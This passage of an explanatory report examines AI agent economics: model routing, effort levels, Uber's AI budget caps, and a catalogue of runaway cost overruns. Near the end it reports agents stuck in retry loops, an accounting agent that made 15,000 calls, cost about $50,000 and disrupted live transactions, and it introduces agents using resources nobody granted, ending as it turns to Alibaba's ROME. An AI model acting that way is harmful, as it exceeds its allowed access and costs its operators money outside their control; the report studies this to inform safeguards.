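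Ergo also finished the AI SWE tasks in 14.3 minutes on average, about 3.5 times as fast as Opus, according to Amazon. A failed first attempt therefore delays a task by less than a third of the time an Opus run takes, plus the wait for someone to check the result. If that wait is half a day, the model's speed has little effect on the total delay.

The calculation so far assumes that reviewers catch every failure. Suppose instead that they miss one in ten. From 100 Ergo attempts, they would accept 65 good results and 3.5 bad ones, so 5.1% of the accepted work would be faulty. For Opus, they would accept 85 good results and 1.5 bad ones, or 1.7% faulty. Faulty work would be about three times as common with the smaller model. This matters little for a draft that someone will edit anyway, but one bad payment or change to a customer database can cost more than the company saves on all its runs.

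Escalation also needs a trigger. Automatic tests can provide one cheaply for code, but much office work has no such tests. The agent itself is a poor substitute, because Bai and colleagues found that models keep working on tasks they can't solve.

### Choosing a model in advance

Routing means choosing the model before the work begins. The router can be a fixed rule, such as sending all invoice processing to the small model, or a model trained to predict which tasks need a more capable one.

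A perfect router would send Ergo only the 65 tasks it can solve and send the other 35 to Opus. This would cost 0.415c in tokens and require one check per task, compared with 0.45c and 1.35 checks for escalation. Nearly all of the router's benefit comes from needing fewer checks, because a failed Ergo run costs so little in tokens.

This is why even a fairly inaccurate router can be worthwhile. A router that recognizes 80% of the tasks Ergo can solve and 80% of those it can't would send 59 of 100 tasks to Ergo and 41 to Opus, and 81 would succeed. Routing costs less per accepted task than escalation once a check costs more than about $2, and less than using Opus for everything until a check costs about ten times as much as an Opus run. But it leaves four more tasks unfinished than escalation does, and someone still has to deal with them.

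Whether a router can reach 80% is a harder question, because hard tasks can look easy beforehand, even to the professional developers in Bai and colleagues' study. For example, a router given only a one-line request to fix a date on an invoice can't determine whether the fix needs a single edit or involves time zones in four programs.

Companies can partly avoid the problem by measuring each model's record on each type of task and routing tasks accordingly. If Ergo's acceptance rate is 95% on dependency updates and 40% on database changes, a simple rule based on task type will capture much of the saving. The rule works best for repetitive jobs with a long record and is little help with a new kind of task.

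### Planners and workers

A company can also split a single task between models. A larger model plans the work and reviews the results, while subagents on smaller models do the parts that take many turns. In July 2026, Willison set this up with one sentence telling Claude Code to judge which "lower power model" suited each coding task and to run that model in a subagent. Claude Code saved the instruction as a standing preference.

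The 100-turn example run cost $2.24 on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The same run would cost $4.48 on Opus 5.5, which costs twice as much for each kind of token. If Opus instead plans for 10 turns and gives half of the work to each of two Sonnet subagents, which take 50 turns each, the planning costs about 35 cents and each subagent 89 cents, for a total of $2.13. About a quarter of the saving over the single Opus run comes from the shorter histories, which an all-Opus team would also have, and the rest comes from Sonnet's lower price. The calculation assumes that the job divides cleanly in half and that the subagents don't read the same files twice.

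Cursor has reported a much larger saving. Building a web browser from scratch cost it a little more than $10,000 with GPT-5.5 alone, and $1,339 with its own model, Composer, working alongside Opus 4.8. The blog post *bootstrapping your intelligence stack* (2026) quotes these figures from a July 2026 Wall Street Journal article by Angel Au-Yeung, Katherine Bindley and Tina Li about companies that match the model to the job.

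The product may have been a rebuild of SQLite, a widely used database program, rather than a browser. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026), Cursor's own account, describes the SQLite rebuild as the experiment with different mixes of models and the browser as a project from earlier in the year. Lin also credits better coordination between agents with delivering similar quality at a fraction of the cost, so the $1,339 doesn't show how much a company would save by changing only the models. Cursor has a commercial interest in the result because it sells Composer. Few companies have jobs as large and as precisely specified as rebuilding a known program.

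Dividing a task between models adds a cost, because one model can't use another's cached text. According to InfoQ's *月烧 1.5 万亿 token，年烧 1.32 亿美元？* (2026), an article on one engineer's heavy token use, Opus 5.5 costs $0.20 per million tokens for cache reads and $4 for new input. Writing to the cache costs $5 per million. If a company moves the example run from Sonnet to Opus after turn 50, Opus has to process all 120,000 tokens of context and write them to its own cache. That costs 60 cents, compared with 89 cents for the first 50 turns on Sonnet.

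Moving to a cheaper model can also lose money. Suppose Opus has built up the same 120,000 tokens of context and passes them to a Sonnet subagent. Sonnet has to write the context to its own cache for 30 cents, while Opus could have read it for 2.4 cents. Sonnet saves a little over 2 cents on each later turn, so the switch pays off only if about 13 turns remain. Claude Code avoids this expense when it copies an agent on the same model. Tunguz writes in *aftermarket harnesses* that the copies start with 99% identical text, which saves 90%. A copy on a cheaper model would lose that discount.

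Giving the subagent a short written brief avoids most of the problem, because it then starts with a few thousand tokens instead of the planner's whole history. But the brief may leave out something the subagent needs, and the subagent will then use extra turns to find it again. Routers that can change models during a session need to account for all this. Cursor trains its router to allow for the cost of losing the cache, according to Plushcap (2026), which summarizes company blogs.

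### Long tasks and small errors

The smaller model did worst on Amazon's longest tasks, largely because small error rates compound over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a single mistake ruins the result, it completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. At 98% per step, it completes only 13%, a nearly threefold difference that would hardly show in a short test.

Amazon's results roughly fit this pattern. Opus solved 85.3% of the AI SWE tasks and 60.1% of the longest tasks, the drop expected if each long task were a chain of about 3.2 ordinary ones. On that basis, Ergo's 65.4% on the AI SWE tasks would fall to 26% on the longest tasks, and it actually scored 20.5%. The two tests contain different work, so the fit may be partly luck. Multiplying success rates can also underestimate a model that tests its work as it goes, because it can notice and repair its own mistakes.

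Checking the work after each stage lowers the cost per accepted job, especially for the smaller model. Suppose a job has three stages, and Ergo gets each one right 65% of the time. If the company checks only at the end, 27% of attempts succeed. If it checks after each stage and repeats only the stage that failed, the cost per accepted job falls by a factor of 2.4, assuming that three partial checks take as long as one full check and that retries are independent. For a model that gets each stage right 85% of the time, the cost falls by a factor of only 1.4.

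Dividing a task between a planner and workers can also help, because the planner can check each piece before the next one depends on it. This works well for software with a test for every component. A market analysis is harder to divide, because a wrong assumption in the first stage may look reasonable until the conclusions are drawn.

### Raising the effort level

Before changing models, a company can change the effort level of its current one. Charts in Anthropic's launch post for Sonnet 5 plot the model's score against its cost at several effort levels on BrowseComp, a test of searching the web for information, and OSWorld-Verified, the desktop test.

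On both, Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 at any given cost. Anthropic says the model is much more cost-efficient at medium effort, and that at higher effort it can match Opus 4.8 on some tasks. Matching Opus 4.8's score doesn't necessarily save money. On AA-Briefcase, Sonnet 5 tied with Opus 4.8 but took more than three times as many turns. Even if every turn were the same size, its runs would cost about a third more despite its lower price per token, and the growing history would add to that.

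The curves also depend on how the tester sets up the agent. Anthropic replaced the BrowseComp chart on launch day because the original, made with a simpler method, had understated Sonnet 5's performance. The corrected chart came from runs that allowed 10 million tokens per task and used compaction.

Under the cost formula, more effort is worth paying for if it raises the success rate by a larger factor than it raises r + k, the combined cost of a run and its check. In Smékal's tests of Kimi K3, going from low to maximum effort raised the cost of a run from 12 cents to 56. If checking were free, the success rate would have to rise almost fivefold to justify maximum effort. If each check costs $5, the combined cost rises only from $5.12 to $5.56, and an increase in the success rate from 80% to 87% is enough. Companies whose employees review every result should therefore tend to use higher effort,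 while companies with automatic tests can start with low effort and try again if a result fails.

When a company chooses a model, the success rate matters more than the price of tokens if checking a run costs far more than the run itself.

### How small can the model be?

Ergo and Sonnet 5 are cheap only compared with the top models. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025) argues for using much smaller ones. It defines a small language model as one that runs on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one user's agent, which in 2025 meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. It argues that these models can handle most of the calls an agent makes, and that large models should be used only where a task needs general reasoning or open conversation.

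Belcak and colleagues argue that agents use only a small part of a large language model's abilities. An agent's harness gives the model detailed instructions and requests narrow outputs, such as a tool call in one exact format. A small model can learn that format in a few hours of extra training on a graphics processor, using examples from the agent's own logs. They recommend recording the agent's calls to the model, removing private data, grouping similar requests, and training a small model for each group on 10,000 to 100,000 examples. They estimate that running a model with 7 billion parameters takes 10 to 30 times less time, energy and computation than running one with 70 to 175 billion.

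One objection to using smaller models is that a large model of the same generation understands language better, even on narrow tasks. Belcak and colleagues answer that extra training can close the gap on a particular task, that a small model is cheap enough to run that it can reason for longer, and that agents break complex problems into pieces too simple for broad understanding to matter. Their answer depends mostly on the last point, which is also the weakest, because something has to break the problem down correctly and notice when a piece isn't simple after all. In their own design, a large model may still do this.

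Belcak and colleagues concede more to the objection that large providers benefit from scale, and they consider the question unresolved. A large provider can keep its servers busy with requests from thousands of customers, while a company running its own specialized model may leave a server idle for most of the day. A server that is busy a tenth of the time costs ten times as much per task as one that is always busy, which cancels the lower end of their estimated advantage for small models. The company also has to pay people to maintain the system. Some small commercial models, such as Claude Haiku 5.5, cost only $0.10 per million input tokens, so it is hard for a company to save money by using its own hardware.

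In *Rethinking Scale*, Wang and Brorsson (2026) tested 27 open models, nearly all with fewer than 10 billion parameters, on samples from 20 sets of financial tasks. Each model did the tasks in three ways: by answering directly, as a single agent with a calculator and search tools, and as a team in which a supervisor passed tasks to three specialists. The agents could take at most five turns.

| | Direct answer | Single agent | Team of agents |
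|---|---|---|---|
| Valid responses | 99.7% | 79.9% | 72.0% |
| Tokens per task | 2,356 | 8,040 | 14,618 |
| Tokens per valid response | 2,364 | 10,060 | 20,300 |
| Average time | 12 seconds | 23 seconds | 23 seconds |

A response counts as valid if it arrives without a crash, a timeout or a broken format, even if it is wrong. One in five single-agent attempts produced no valid response. Many ran out of context, and in the teams the supervisor often failed to pass the task on. When single agents did produce valid responses, these were better on average than direct answers, particularly for answering questions and writing summaries. The teams barely improved on direct answers while using six times as many tokens. For simple jobs such as finding names in a text, direct answers were often best.

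These results count against using small models in agents without training them for the job, and particularly against letting them supervise each other. They don't refute Belcak and colleagues, whose proposal depends on such training. Wang and Brorsson didn't train any of their models or compare them with a large one. Many of the models were also old by 2026, including one from the Llama 2 family. Wang and Brorsson recommend an inexpensive safeguard, which is to have the harness ask the model for a direct answer when the agent gets stuck.

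Harvey, the legal AI company, has tried the training that Belcak and colleagues recommend, although on Kimi K2.6, a model far above their size limit. In *Three forces are reshaping the AI cost structure*, Tunguz quotes the results for 100 tasks from Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark. Training raised the share of tasks on which Kimi met every criterion from 11% to 15%, compared with 14% for Opus. The trained Kimi succeeded on only one more task than Opus, so the two models were about equally good, but the 100 tasks cost $84 on Kimi and $954 on Opus, about 11 times as much.

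That comes to $5.60 per fully correct task for Kimi and $68 for Opus. But both models failed at least one criterion on about 85% of the tasks, and a law firm can find out which ones only by having someone read the work. If each check costs $100, the cost per fully correct task rises to $672 with Kimi and $782 with Opus. Kimi then costs 14% less than Opus, compared with about 92% less without the checks.

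## Do cheaper agents lower a company's total bill?

Moving a job to a cheaper model usually lowers the cost of that job, but it lowers the company's total bill only if employees don't respond by starting many more runs.

The 100-turn example run costs $4.48 on Claude Opus 5.5 and $2.24 on Sonnet 5.5. Suppose a company makes 1,000 such runs a month on Opus, for $4,480, and then moves them all to Sonnet. The monthly bill falls to $2,240 if the number of runs stays the same, but rises to $6,720 if employees find new jobs for the cheaper agents and the number triples. Because the price has halved, the company breaks even at 2,000 runs. Total spending rises whenever use grows by a larger factor than the price falls.

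### The rebound effect

Economists call this extra use the rebound effect. When it outweighs the saving, they call it the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that coal consumption had risen sharply even though Watt's steam engine used coal more efficiently.

Whether cheaper agents lower the total bill depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which use grows when the price falls by 1%. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) derives the rule that a lower price raises total spending only if the elasticity is above 1. It predicts an elasticity above 1 for AI, because lower prices make new uses worthwhile, but doesn't measure it. The closest measurements are for rented cloud computers. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites an estimate of 1.2 for Amazon's cloud service in 2013, later averages of 0.63 to 0.94 for different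 groups of machines, and another estimate of about 0.5. If the price halved, an elasticity of 1.2 would raise total spending by 15%, while an elasticity of 0.5 would lower it by 29%.

The evidence on AI tokens is also mixed. *State of AI* (2026) analyzes 100 trillion tokens sold through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models from many developers. Overall demand responded little to price, but use of some cheap, efficient models rose sharply as their prices fell, partly because customers used longer contexts and ran more iterations.

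Raw growth figures exaggerate how much falling prices increase AI use. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), OpenRouter's volume rose almost 14,000-fold, from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) estimates that the price of the cheapest class of models halves every 1.1 years, which would reduce it to about a fifth over the same period. New customers and more capable models must explain much of the growth in volume.

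The same problem affects a figure from the consultancy Bain that Rogelberg (2026) cites as an example of the Jevons paradox in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*. Token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while companies' token use grew by 450%, so spending rose to 2.75 times its previous level (5.5 × 0.5). But companies were also upgrading their AI tools that year, and agents use far more tokens than chatbots, so spending might have risen even at constant prices.

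The rebound is probably weak for work with a natural limit. A company that receives 5,000 invoices a month won't process more when its agents get cheaper, but it can always find more software to improve or more competitors to research. Checking also weakens the rebound. If an engineer spends $5 worth of time checking each run, moving from Opus to Sonnet lowers the full cost by 24%, from $9.48 to $7.24, compared with 50% without checking, so the company has less reason to start new runs. Bills are most likely to grow where the work is open-ended and no one checks the results.

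### Uber's budget

The ride-hailing company Uber encouraged employees to use AI tools, particularly Claude Code, as much as possible, and ranked them on internal leaderboards. About 95% of its engineers came to use such tools, according to Outlook Business' *Uber Caps AI Tool Usage After Exhausting Yearly Budget*. In April 2026, Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information that the company had already used up its AI budget for the year. Angelo (2026), in *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*, describes this as the budget for AI coding tools. Mills (2026), in *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps*, writes that the money was gone within the first quarter. Uber was therefore spending three to four times as fast as planned.

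On June 2, Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reported that Uber had limited each employee to $1,500 a month per coding tool. Uber had introduced the limits "in recent months", and they applied only to agentic coding software. Employees could track their spending on a dashboard and ask to exceed the cap, according to Lung's *Uber caps staff use of AI coding tools after blowing its budget* (2026).

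The cap was so generous that few developers elsewhere would have reached it. Willison calculated that an engineer using two tools could spend $36,000 a year, about 11% of the median pay package of a US software engineer at Uber. *Is “tokenmaxxing” cost effective?* (2026), by Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, covers 12,000 developers at 200 companies in the first quarter of 2026. It estimates that the median user cost $52 a month and a user at the 90th percentile $691.

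In August, Uber engineer Medisetty (2026) reported in *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* that total AI spending had "relatively stabilized" since April. Between February and mid-August, weekly users grew 7-fold and weekly agent requests 9.4-fold. Most of the growth in requests came from new users, because requests per user grew by only about a third.

But stable spending can still be high. Uber's costs rose overall between February and August, and they leveled off at about the time the budget ran out. If Uber kept spending at the average rate of the first four months, it would finish the year at about three times its original budget.

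### Uber's cost equation

Medisetty breaks the bill down into six terms:

total spending = users × sessions per user × turns per session × requests per turn × tokens per request × price per token

A request here is one call to the model, or one pass of the agent's loop. Uber uses "turn" for something longer, apparently an engineer's message and all the requests the agent makes in response. Because the terms multiply, cutting each of the last four by 20% would lower the cost of a session by 59%.

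Uber wants more users and more sessions per user. To discourage waste, it shows engineers the running cost of a session in their terminal and messages them when they reach 50%, 80% and 100% of their expected spending.

Engineers may also use fewer turns per session if they can see when a conversation has become expensive. A dashboard searches past sessions for 16 wasteful patterns and calculates what each one cost. The example in Medisetty's post shows $4,162 spent on 433 sessions. Although 95% of requests for stored text succeeded, cache misses cost $1,098, about a quarter of the total.

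Uber tries to reduce requests per turn by shortening its agents' searches. Its code has hundreds of millions of lines, and agents spend most of their turns looking for information. Uber built a searchable map that connects code, teams, incident reports and data tables from more than 30 internal systems. In Medisetty's example, an agent with the map found the right table and answered a question in 38 seconds. The same model without the map searched for 20 minutes, started two subagents and wrongly concluded that no one could query the data. Uber chose this single example, so it doesn't show the average saving.

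Uber reduces tokens per request in several ways. The harness compacts the context when it reaches 400,000 tokens, even if the model accepts 1 million. On Opus 5.5, reading 1 million cached tokens costs 20 cents per request, while reading 400,000 costs 8 cents. Uber also set the default effort level to medium and extended the cache for engineers' own sessions from five minutes to an hour, because engineers often leave sessions idle. Subagents kept the five-minute cache because they seldom pause.

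Tool descriptions were another large expense. An agent with more than 100 tools installed sent 50,000 to 70,000 tokens of descriptions with every request. Uber's agents now look up a tool when they need it. In the 100-turn example on Sonnet 5.5, carrying 60,000 extra tokens would add 74 cents to a $2.24 run.

Agents can also combine several tool calls in one script, so that intermediate results never enter the context. For example, a database query normally takes one request to start, two to five more to check whether it has finished, and another to fetch the result. Using a script cut token use for a one-row query from 903 to 402. For a query that returned 50 rows of a very wide table, it cut token use from 1.4 million to 900, because the agent received only a summary.

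To lower the last term, price per token, Uber routes work to cheaper models. It tests models for its code-review agent on real code changes with known bugs, compares their accuracy, cost and reliability, and repeats the comparison as new models appear. In engineers' own sessions, subagents run on a cheaper model unless the engineer chooses otherwise.

### How much did Uber save?

Uber measured its savings on one model so that switching models wouldn't affect the result. Its cost per 1,000 requests fell by almost 34% from a peak in April, and its cost per session fell by 52% from a peak in June. Measuring from a peak makes the savings look larger. Uber's session data also start only at the end of May, so we can't tell whether a session in August cost less than one in February. The average cost of a session can also fall because people start more short ones.

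However, the 34% excludes any savings from moving work to cheaper models or making fewer requests. With requests 34% cheaper, Uber could make 52% more of them for the same money. If requests grew by more than that after April, the savings from moving work to cheaper models probably covered much of the cost of the additional requests.

In August, Naga wrote that costs had fallen "Not because we've restricted access", and credited engineering. Uber's spokesperson confirmed the $1,500 caps two months earlier. The two statements are compatible if "access" means permission to use the tools at all, since the number of users grew. Uber may also have relaxed the caps in the meantime. According to Medisetty, each engineer has a single spending tier across all interactive tools and needs a manager's approval to move to a higher one, an arrangement meant "to avoid imposing strict caps".

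An approval requirement still restrains spending. Uber introduced its caps and its engineering changes within a few months of each other, so its total bill isn't enough to determine how much each contributed. The lower cost per request is better evidence that the engineering changes helped, because a monthly cap doesn't directly reduce that cost. But engineers close to their limit may have kept their contexts shorter, which would also reduce it.

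### From leaderboards to limits

Uber's leaderboards were part of a trend called tokenmaxxing, in which companies treated high token use as a sign of productivity. An internal leaderboard at Meta covered more than 85,000 employees and listed the top 250, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *‘Tokenmaxxing’ as a weird new trend*. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips that process these tokens, said that something was wrong if an engineer paid $500,000 a year wasn't using $250,000 worth of tokens.

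These rewards raised spending regardless of the price of tokens. *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (Conaway, 2026) cites reports that some developers ran agents on nonsense projects to stay above their company's average.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Tokenminimizing* that by mid-June, AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart were limiting employees' use of AI and Amazon had scrapped its leaderboard. A Bain consultant quoted in *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as 'tokenmaxxing' fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026) said that large clients' token costs were doubling almost every other month. At $200 a month per developer, a company with 20,000 developers pays $4 million a month.

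Companies kept tightening their limits in the fall. Accenture limited employees to $29 a month on Claude, although some had been spending as much as $1,000 (Cox, 2026, *Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude*). Apple lowered its existing cap in November (Tilo, 2026, *Apple lowers employees' AI spending cap*). At Sonnet 5.5's prices, $29 pays for about 13 of the 100-turn example runs, and Uber's $1,500 for about 670.

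Vendors were changing how they charged at the same time. GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot, its coding assistant, would switch to metered billing on June 1. Under the old plans, a short question and an agent session lasting several hours could cost the customer the same, and GitHub absorbed much of the extra cost. Under the new billing, the $19 monthly fee for a business user includes $19 of credits, which agents use up at the list price of their tokens. The credits cover about eight of the example runs. A company can pool its employees' credits and decide whether to pay for more when they run out. Anthropic also moved from a flat fee to charging for use, according to Angelo.

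A company can save money by choosing a smaller model if it pays for each run, but not if it pays a flat subscription, because extra runs then add nothing to its bill. The switch from flat subscriptions to metered billing may also have raised some bills in 2026 without any increase in use, because customers began paying costs that vendors had previously covered.

### What the spending buys

A larger bill may be worth paying if the company gets enough extra work for it. In May, Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said the company couldn't yet connect its AI use to more useful features for customers.

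Most available measurements come from programming, where researchers can count pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). In Jellyfish's data for the first quarter of 2026, the fifth of developers who spent the least each used about $3 worth of tokens and completed 11 pull requests. The fifth who spent the most each used $1,822 worth and completed 23. If the spending caused the whole difference, each additional pull request cost about $152, or two and a half hours' pay for an engineer who costs $60 an hour. Many code changes take longer than that to write by hand. But the heavy users may have been more productive to begin with, in which case each additional pull request cost more than $152.

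*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) avoided part of this problem by comparing each developer's work before and after they started using AI. The study covered 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double merged pull requests per engineer. The company, which did not limit token use, came close to its target after ten months, and the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. But pull requests per reviewer also doubled, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

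*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI spending at that company rose at least 20-fold while output roughly doubled, so spending per merged pull request rose about tenfold. The ratio is this high because spending started low. At a typical company in a later Jellyfish report, the median user's monthly cost rose 16-fold between August 2025 and May 2026, from $5 to $81, which is still less than two hours of an engineer's pay.

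Agarwal and colleagues also followed 404 engineers at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, for five weeks. Engineers made about 10% more commits (saved changes to the code) in weeks when they used twice as many tokens as usual. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, heavy users spent 39 to 240 times as much as light users. Up to two-fifths of token use didn't vary with the number of commits.

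Some of that was probably useful. In a company survey, technical staff reported using coding agents for work besides coding, such as research, planning or data analysis, in 89% of their evaluations. They estimated that an agent saved them a median of 10 hours a week. But such estimates can be badly wrong. In an earlier trial that Agarwal and colleagues cite, developers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down by 19%.

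Heavier use of GitHub Copilot was associated with a larger productivity gain at Microsoft, which owns GitHub. In a study of 16,223 engineers there, *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026), engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests for the same amount of coding time in the weeks when they used Copilot most than in weeks when they didn't use it. The study compares heavy use with none and doesn't measure spending, so it can't show whether the last dollar spent on Copilot was worthwhile.

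The JetBrains results also suggest that a spending cap is a crude way to remove waste. The heaviest third of users accounted for 79% of all tokens, so a cap mainly affects them. But only 36% of their token use was unrelated to commits, compared with about half for everyone else. Agarwal and colleagues recommend trying to lower the cost of each request before capping engineers' spending.

The 10% figure gives a rough idea of how much token spending could pay for itself. An engineer at $60 an hour costs about $10,000 a month. Suppose doubling the engineer's token use really causes 10% more output, and this output is worth 10% of the engineer's cost, or $1,000. Going from $250 of tokens a month to $500 then costs an extra $250 and produces $1,000 of extra output. Each further doubling costs twice as much as the last for about the same gain, so doubling stops paying for itself once the engineer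 spends about $1,000 a month on tokens.

That threshold is very uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues' range for the gain is 2% to 25%, which would put the threshold between $200 and $2,500. Counting the time that coworkers spend reviewing the extra code would also lower it.

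## How do agents run up unplanned costs?

An unexpectedly large bill can come from heavy use, from a fault, or from an agent that takes resources nobody gave it. Uber's overspending in early 2026 counts as heavy use because employees chose to start the runs and wanted the results.

A fault can make an agent spend money without doing any useful work. For example, an agent may call a broken tool hundreds of times because it responds to each failure by trying again. It uses only the model, tools and accounts that the company gave it, but it uses them far more than the task requires. A company can reasonably raise its budget when useful work costs more than expected, but raising the budget for a stuck agent only lets it waste more money.

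An agent can also exceed its permissions, for instance by using processors that the company had reserved for another job. Theft of access to AI models may look similar on an invoice, but it doesn't involve the company's own agents. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes attackers who used stolen access and left victims with hundreds of thousands of dollars in fraudulent cloud charges.

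### A catalog of overruns

Much of the evidence on faults comes from users' complaints. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) searched the public issue trackers of 21 open-source projects, where users report problems and developers reply. Most of the projects are frameworks, which programmers use to build harnesses. Khan kept 110 records from 2023 to April 2026. Khan counts 63 as confirmed incidents, in which a user described an overrun that had already happened. In another 28, a project's developers acknowledged that a spending control was missing or didn't work. Fourteen are requests for such a control, and five are borderline.

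Some of the confirmed incidents have no dollar figure. The largest reported loss, about $2,150, accounts for most of the total, so most of the others must be much smaller.

Khan's catalog can show that similar faults recur in software that different teams wrote independently. It can't show how common overruns are, because Khan chose projects partly for their users' complaints about costs, then searched for terms such as "runaway" and "infinite loop", and nobody counted the runs that went normally. The catalog also omits closed products such as Cursor, and any incident that a company didn't disclose.

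As a check, Khan looked at 20 popular agent projects chosen without regard to cost complaints and found similar reports in 12 of them. Only one person judged these reports, usually from the title and first comment. The result is also a share of projects, so it is little help in estimating the share of runs that overspend.

Khan found no case in which someone prevented an overrun before any user had paid for it. This is unsurprising, since people seldom file complaints when they haven't lost money.

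### How a fault keeps an agent spending

Khan sorted the records by mechanism. The counts below cover all 110 records, including those without a confirmed overrun.

| Mechanism | Records | Frameworks affected |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Costs nobody can see | 22 | 9 |
| Growing context | 13 | 7 |
| Stored data that multiplies | 13 | 5 |
| No spending limit available | 12 | 6 |
| Several subagents spending one budget | 11 | 6 |
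| Settings silently dropped | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media | 6 | 2 |

These counts are rough. A second person sorted the same records independently and agreed only moderately with the first about the mechanisms, with a kappa of 0.44 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed much better on whether a record was a fault or a feature request (0.84). The mechanisms are hard to separate because one incident can involve several. An agent that retries forever, with no spending limit and no display of its costs, would fit three rows of the table.

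A **retry loop** begins when a tool fails and the harness adds the error message to the context. The model then calls the tool again, perhaps with a small change. If the agent can't fix the cause, such as an expired password, the next attempt fails too. The company pays for another full turn with each attempt. Since models have no reliable way to recognize a task they can't solve, the loop may continue until it reaches a limit or a person intervenes.

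Loops can also start in the harness. In one of Khan's records, a Claude Code user spent $235 in four days because of a compaction loop, in which the harness repeatedly shortens the context. This can happen if the shortened context is still long enough to trigger another compaction. Anthropic fixed the fault within two days. A second record with the same pattern refers to at least ten more reports, filed by users between August and December 2025.

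This small, everyday case would be easy to miss. The user spent about $59 a day, or roughly $1,760 over a month, and some engineers spend that much on useful work. At that rate, Uber's $1,500 monthly cap would have taken about 25 days to stop the loop.

**Growing context.** Every long run becomes more expensive as its history builds up, but some harnesses make this much worse. The Mastra framework uses a second model, the observer, to track what an agent has done. In runs with many tool calls, the results built up until the observer received as many as 2 million tokens in a single call. At $2 per million tokens, that call would cost $4, more than the entire 100-turn example run on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

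Shortening the history can reduce costs but also damage the work. The team behind smolagents, another framework, accepted higher bills instead. One of its developers told users that the team had decided against shortening the history because this "would introduce silent errors". An agent that loses an instruction or a test result may carry on without any sign that something is missing.

Images can fill the context even faster. Some harnesses convert an image file to text and send the text to the model. In one of Khan's records, a single image encoded this way overflowed the context 31-fold.

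**Saving an agent's history can multiply stored data.** Suppose a harness saves the full history after every turn so that it can resume the run after a crash. By the end of the 100-turn example run, the context holds 220,000 tokens, but the harness has saved 12.1 million, 55 times as many. At four characters per token, 10,000 such runs would fill about 480 gigabytes, compared with about 9 for the final histories alone. Storage is cheap, so the larger expense probably comes later, if the company pays a model to index all the copies or an agent loads them back into its context.

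**Several subagents spending one budget.** Suppose an agent has $10 left and starts three subagents, each with a job that costs $4. Each subagent's harness checks the budget before starting. If all three checks happen at once, each shows $10 available, so all three jobs run and together cost $12. With 20 subagents, the total would be $80. Each check is accurate, but it happens before the other subagents have recorded their spending. Khan reproduced the problem with three subagents, which overspent in all 30 trials.

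**Frameworks can drop settings.** A programmer turns on a setting, but the framework doesn't pass it on to the model's maker. No error appears, because the request is still valid without the setting. If the setting controls prompt caching, the 100-turn run produces the same work at 11 times the price.

A harness usually tracks spending by adding up the token counts that the model's maker returns with each reply. If a count is incomplete or missing, the harness shows a lower total than the company will have to pay. Khan cites four reports of incomplete counts in the framework Pydantic AI. A count can also go missing when a user cancels a reply partway through.

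Missing information and the lack of a spending limit add to costs only by letting other faults last longer. Together they account for 34 of the 110 records in the catalog, so in nearly a third of the records people couldn't see the fault or couldn't stop it.

### The accounting agent

The user with the compaction loop lost $235 in four days, but an accounting agent at a financial services company ran up about $50,000 in less than an hour. The case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered the report for the news site Help Net Security. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retold the case from that coverage on the blog of a company that runs its own agents.

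According to Churchill, the company had assigned the agent to resolve discrepancies in its ledger and had let it read and change the billing databases directly. The agent came to a record with a corrupted null, the value that normally marks a field as empty. It called a tool to format the record, and the tool failed.

In one case that involved no attacker, an agent kept trying to correct a record that an employee would probably have set aside and asked someone about. Each attempt set off more paid calls to other software. The agent made over 15,000 calls before anyone caught it, and it also disrupted live transactions.

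Most of the $50,000 probably didn't go on ordinary model use. The 15,000 calls cost an average of $3.33 each. A turn in the 100-turn example run costs about 2 cents on Sonnet 5.5 with caching, so 15,000 turns would cost about $336, or about $3,700 without caching. Either the agent was sending enormous contexts to an expensive model, or many of the calls went to other paid services, such as large database queries. Churchill describes the calls as "high-cost API calls" (requests from one program to another) and the bill as cloud charges, which fits both explanations.

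The agent made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour, which is over four a second, but a model usually needs several seconds for one turn. If a turn took five seconds, a single agent could complete 720 turns in an hour and would need to make about 21 calls per turn to reach 15,000. The agent may have written a script that made calls in bulk, or started many subagents. In either case, the number of turns would have been a poor guide to the agent's spending.

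The accounting agent spent money about 20,000 times as fast as the Claude Code user. A company that reviews its spending every evening would catch the slow loop on the first day, if someone recognized it as a fault, but by then the accounting agent's $50,000 would already be gone.

### Resources nobody granted

The accounting agent used only what it had permission to use. Researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba had a more serious problem while training ROME, an open agent model. Their technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), reports that ROME approaches the performance of models with more than 100 billion parameters, so it counts as a smaller model.

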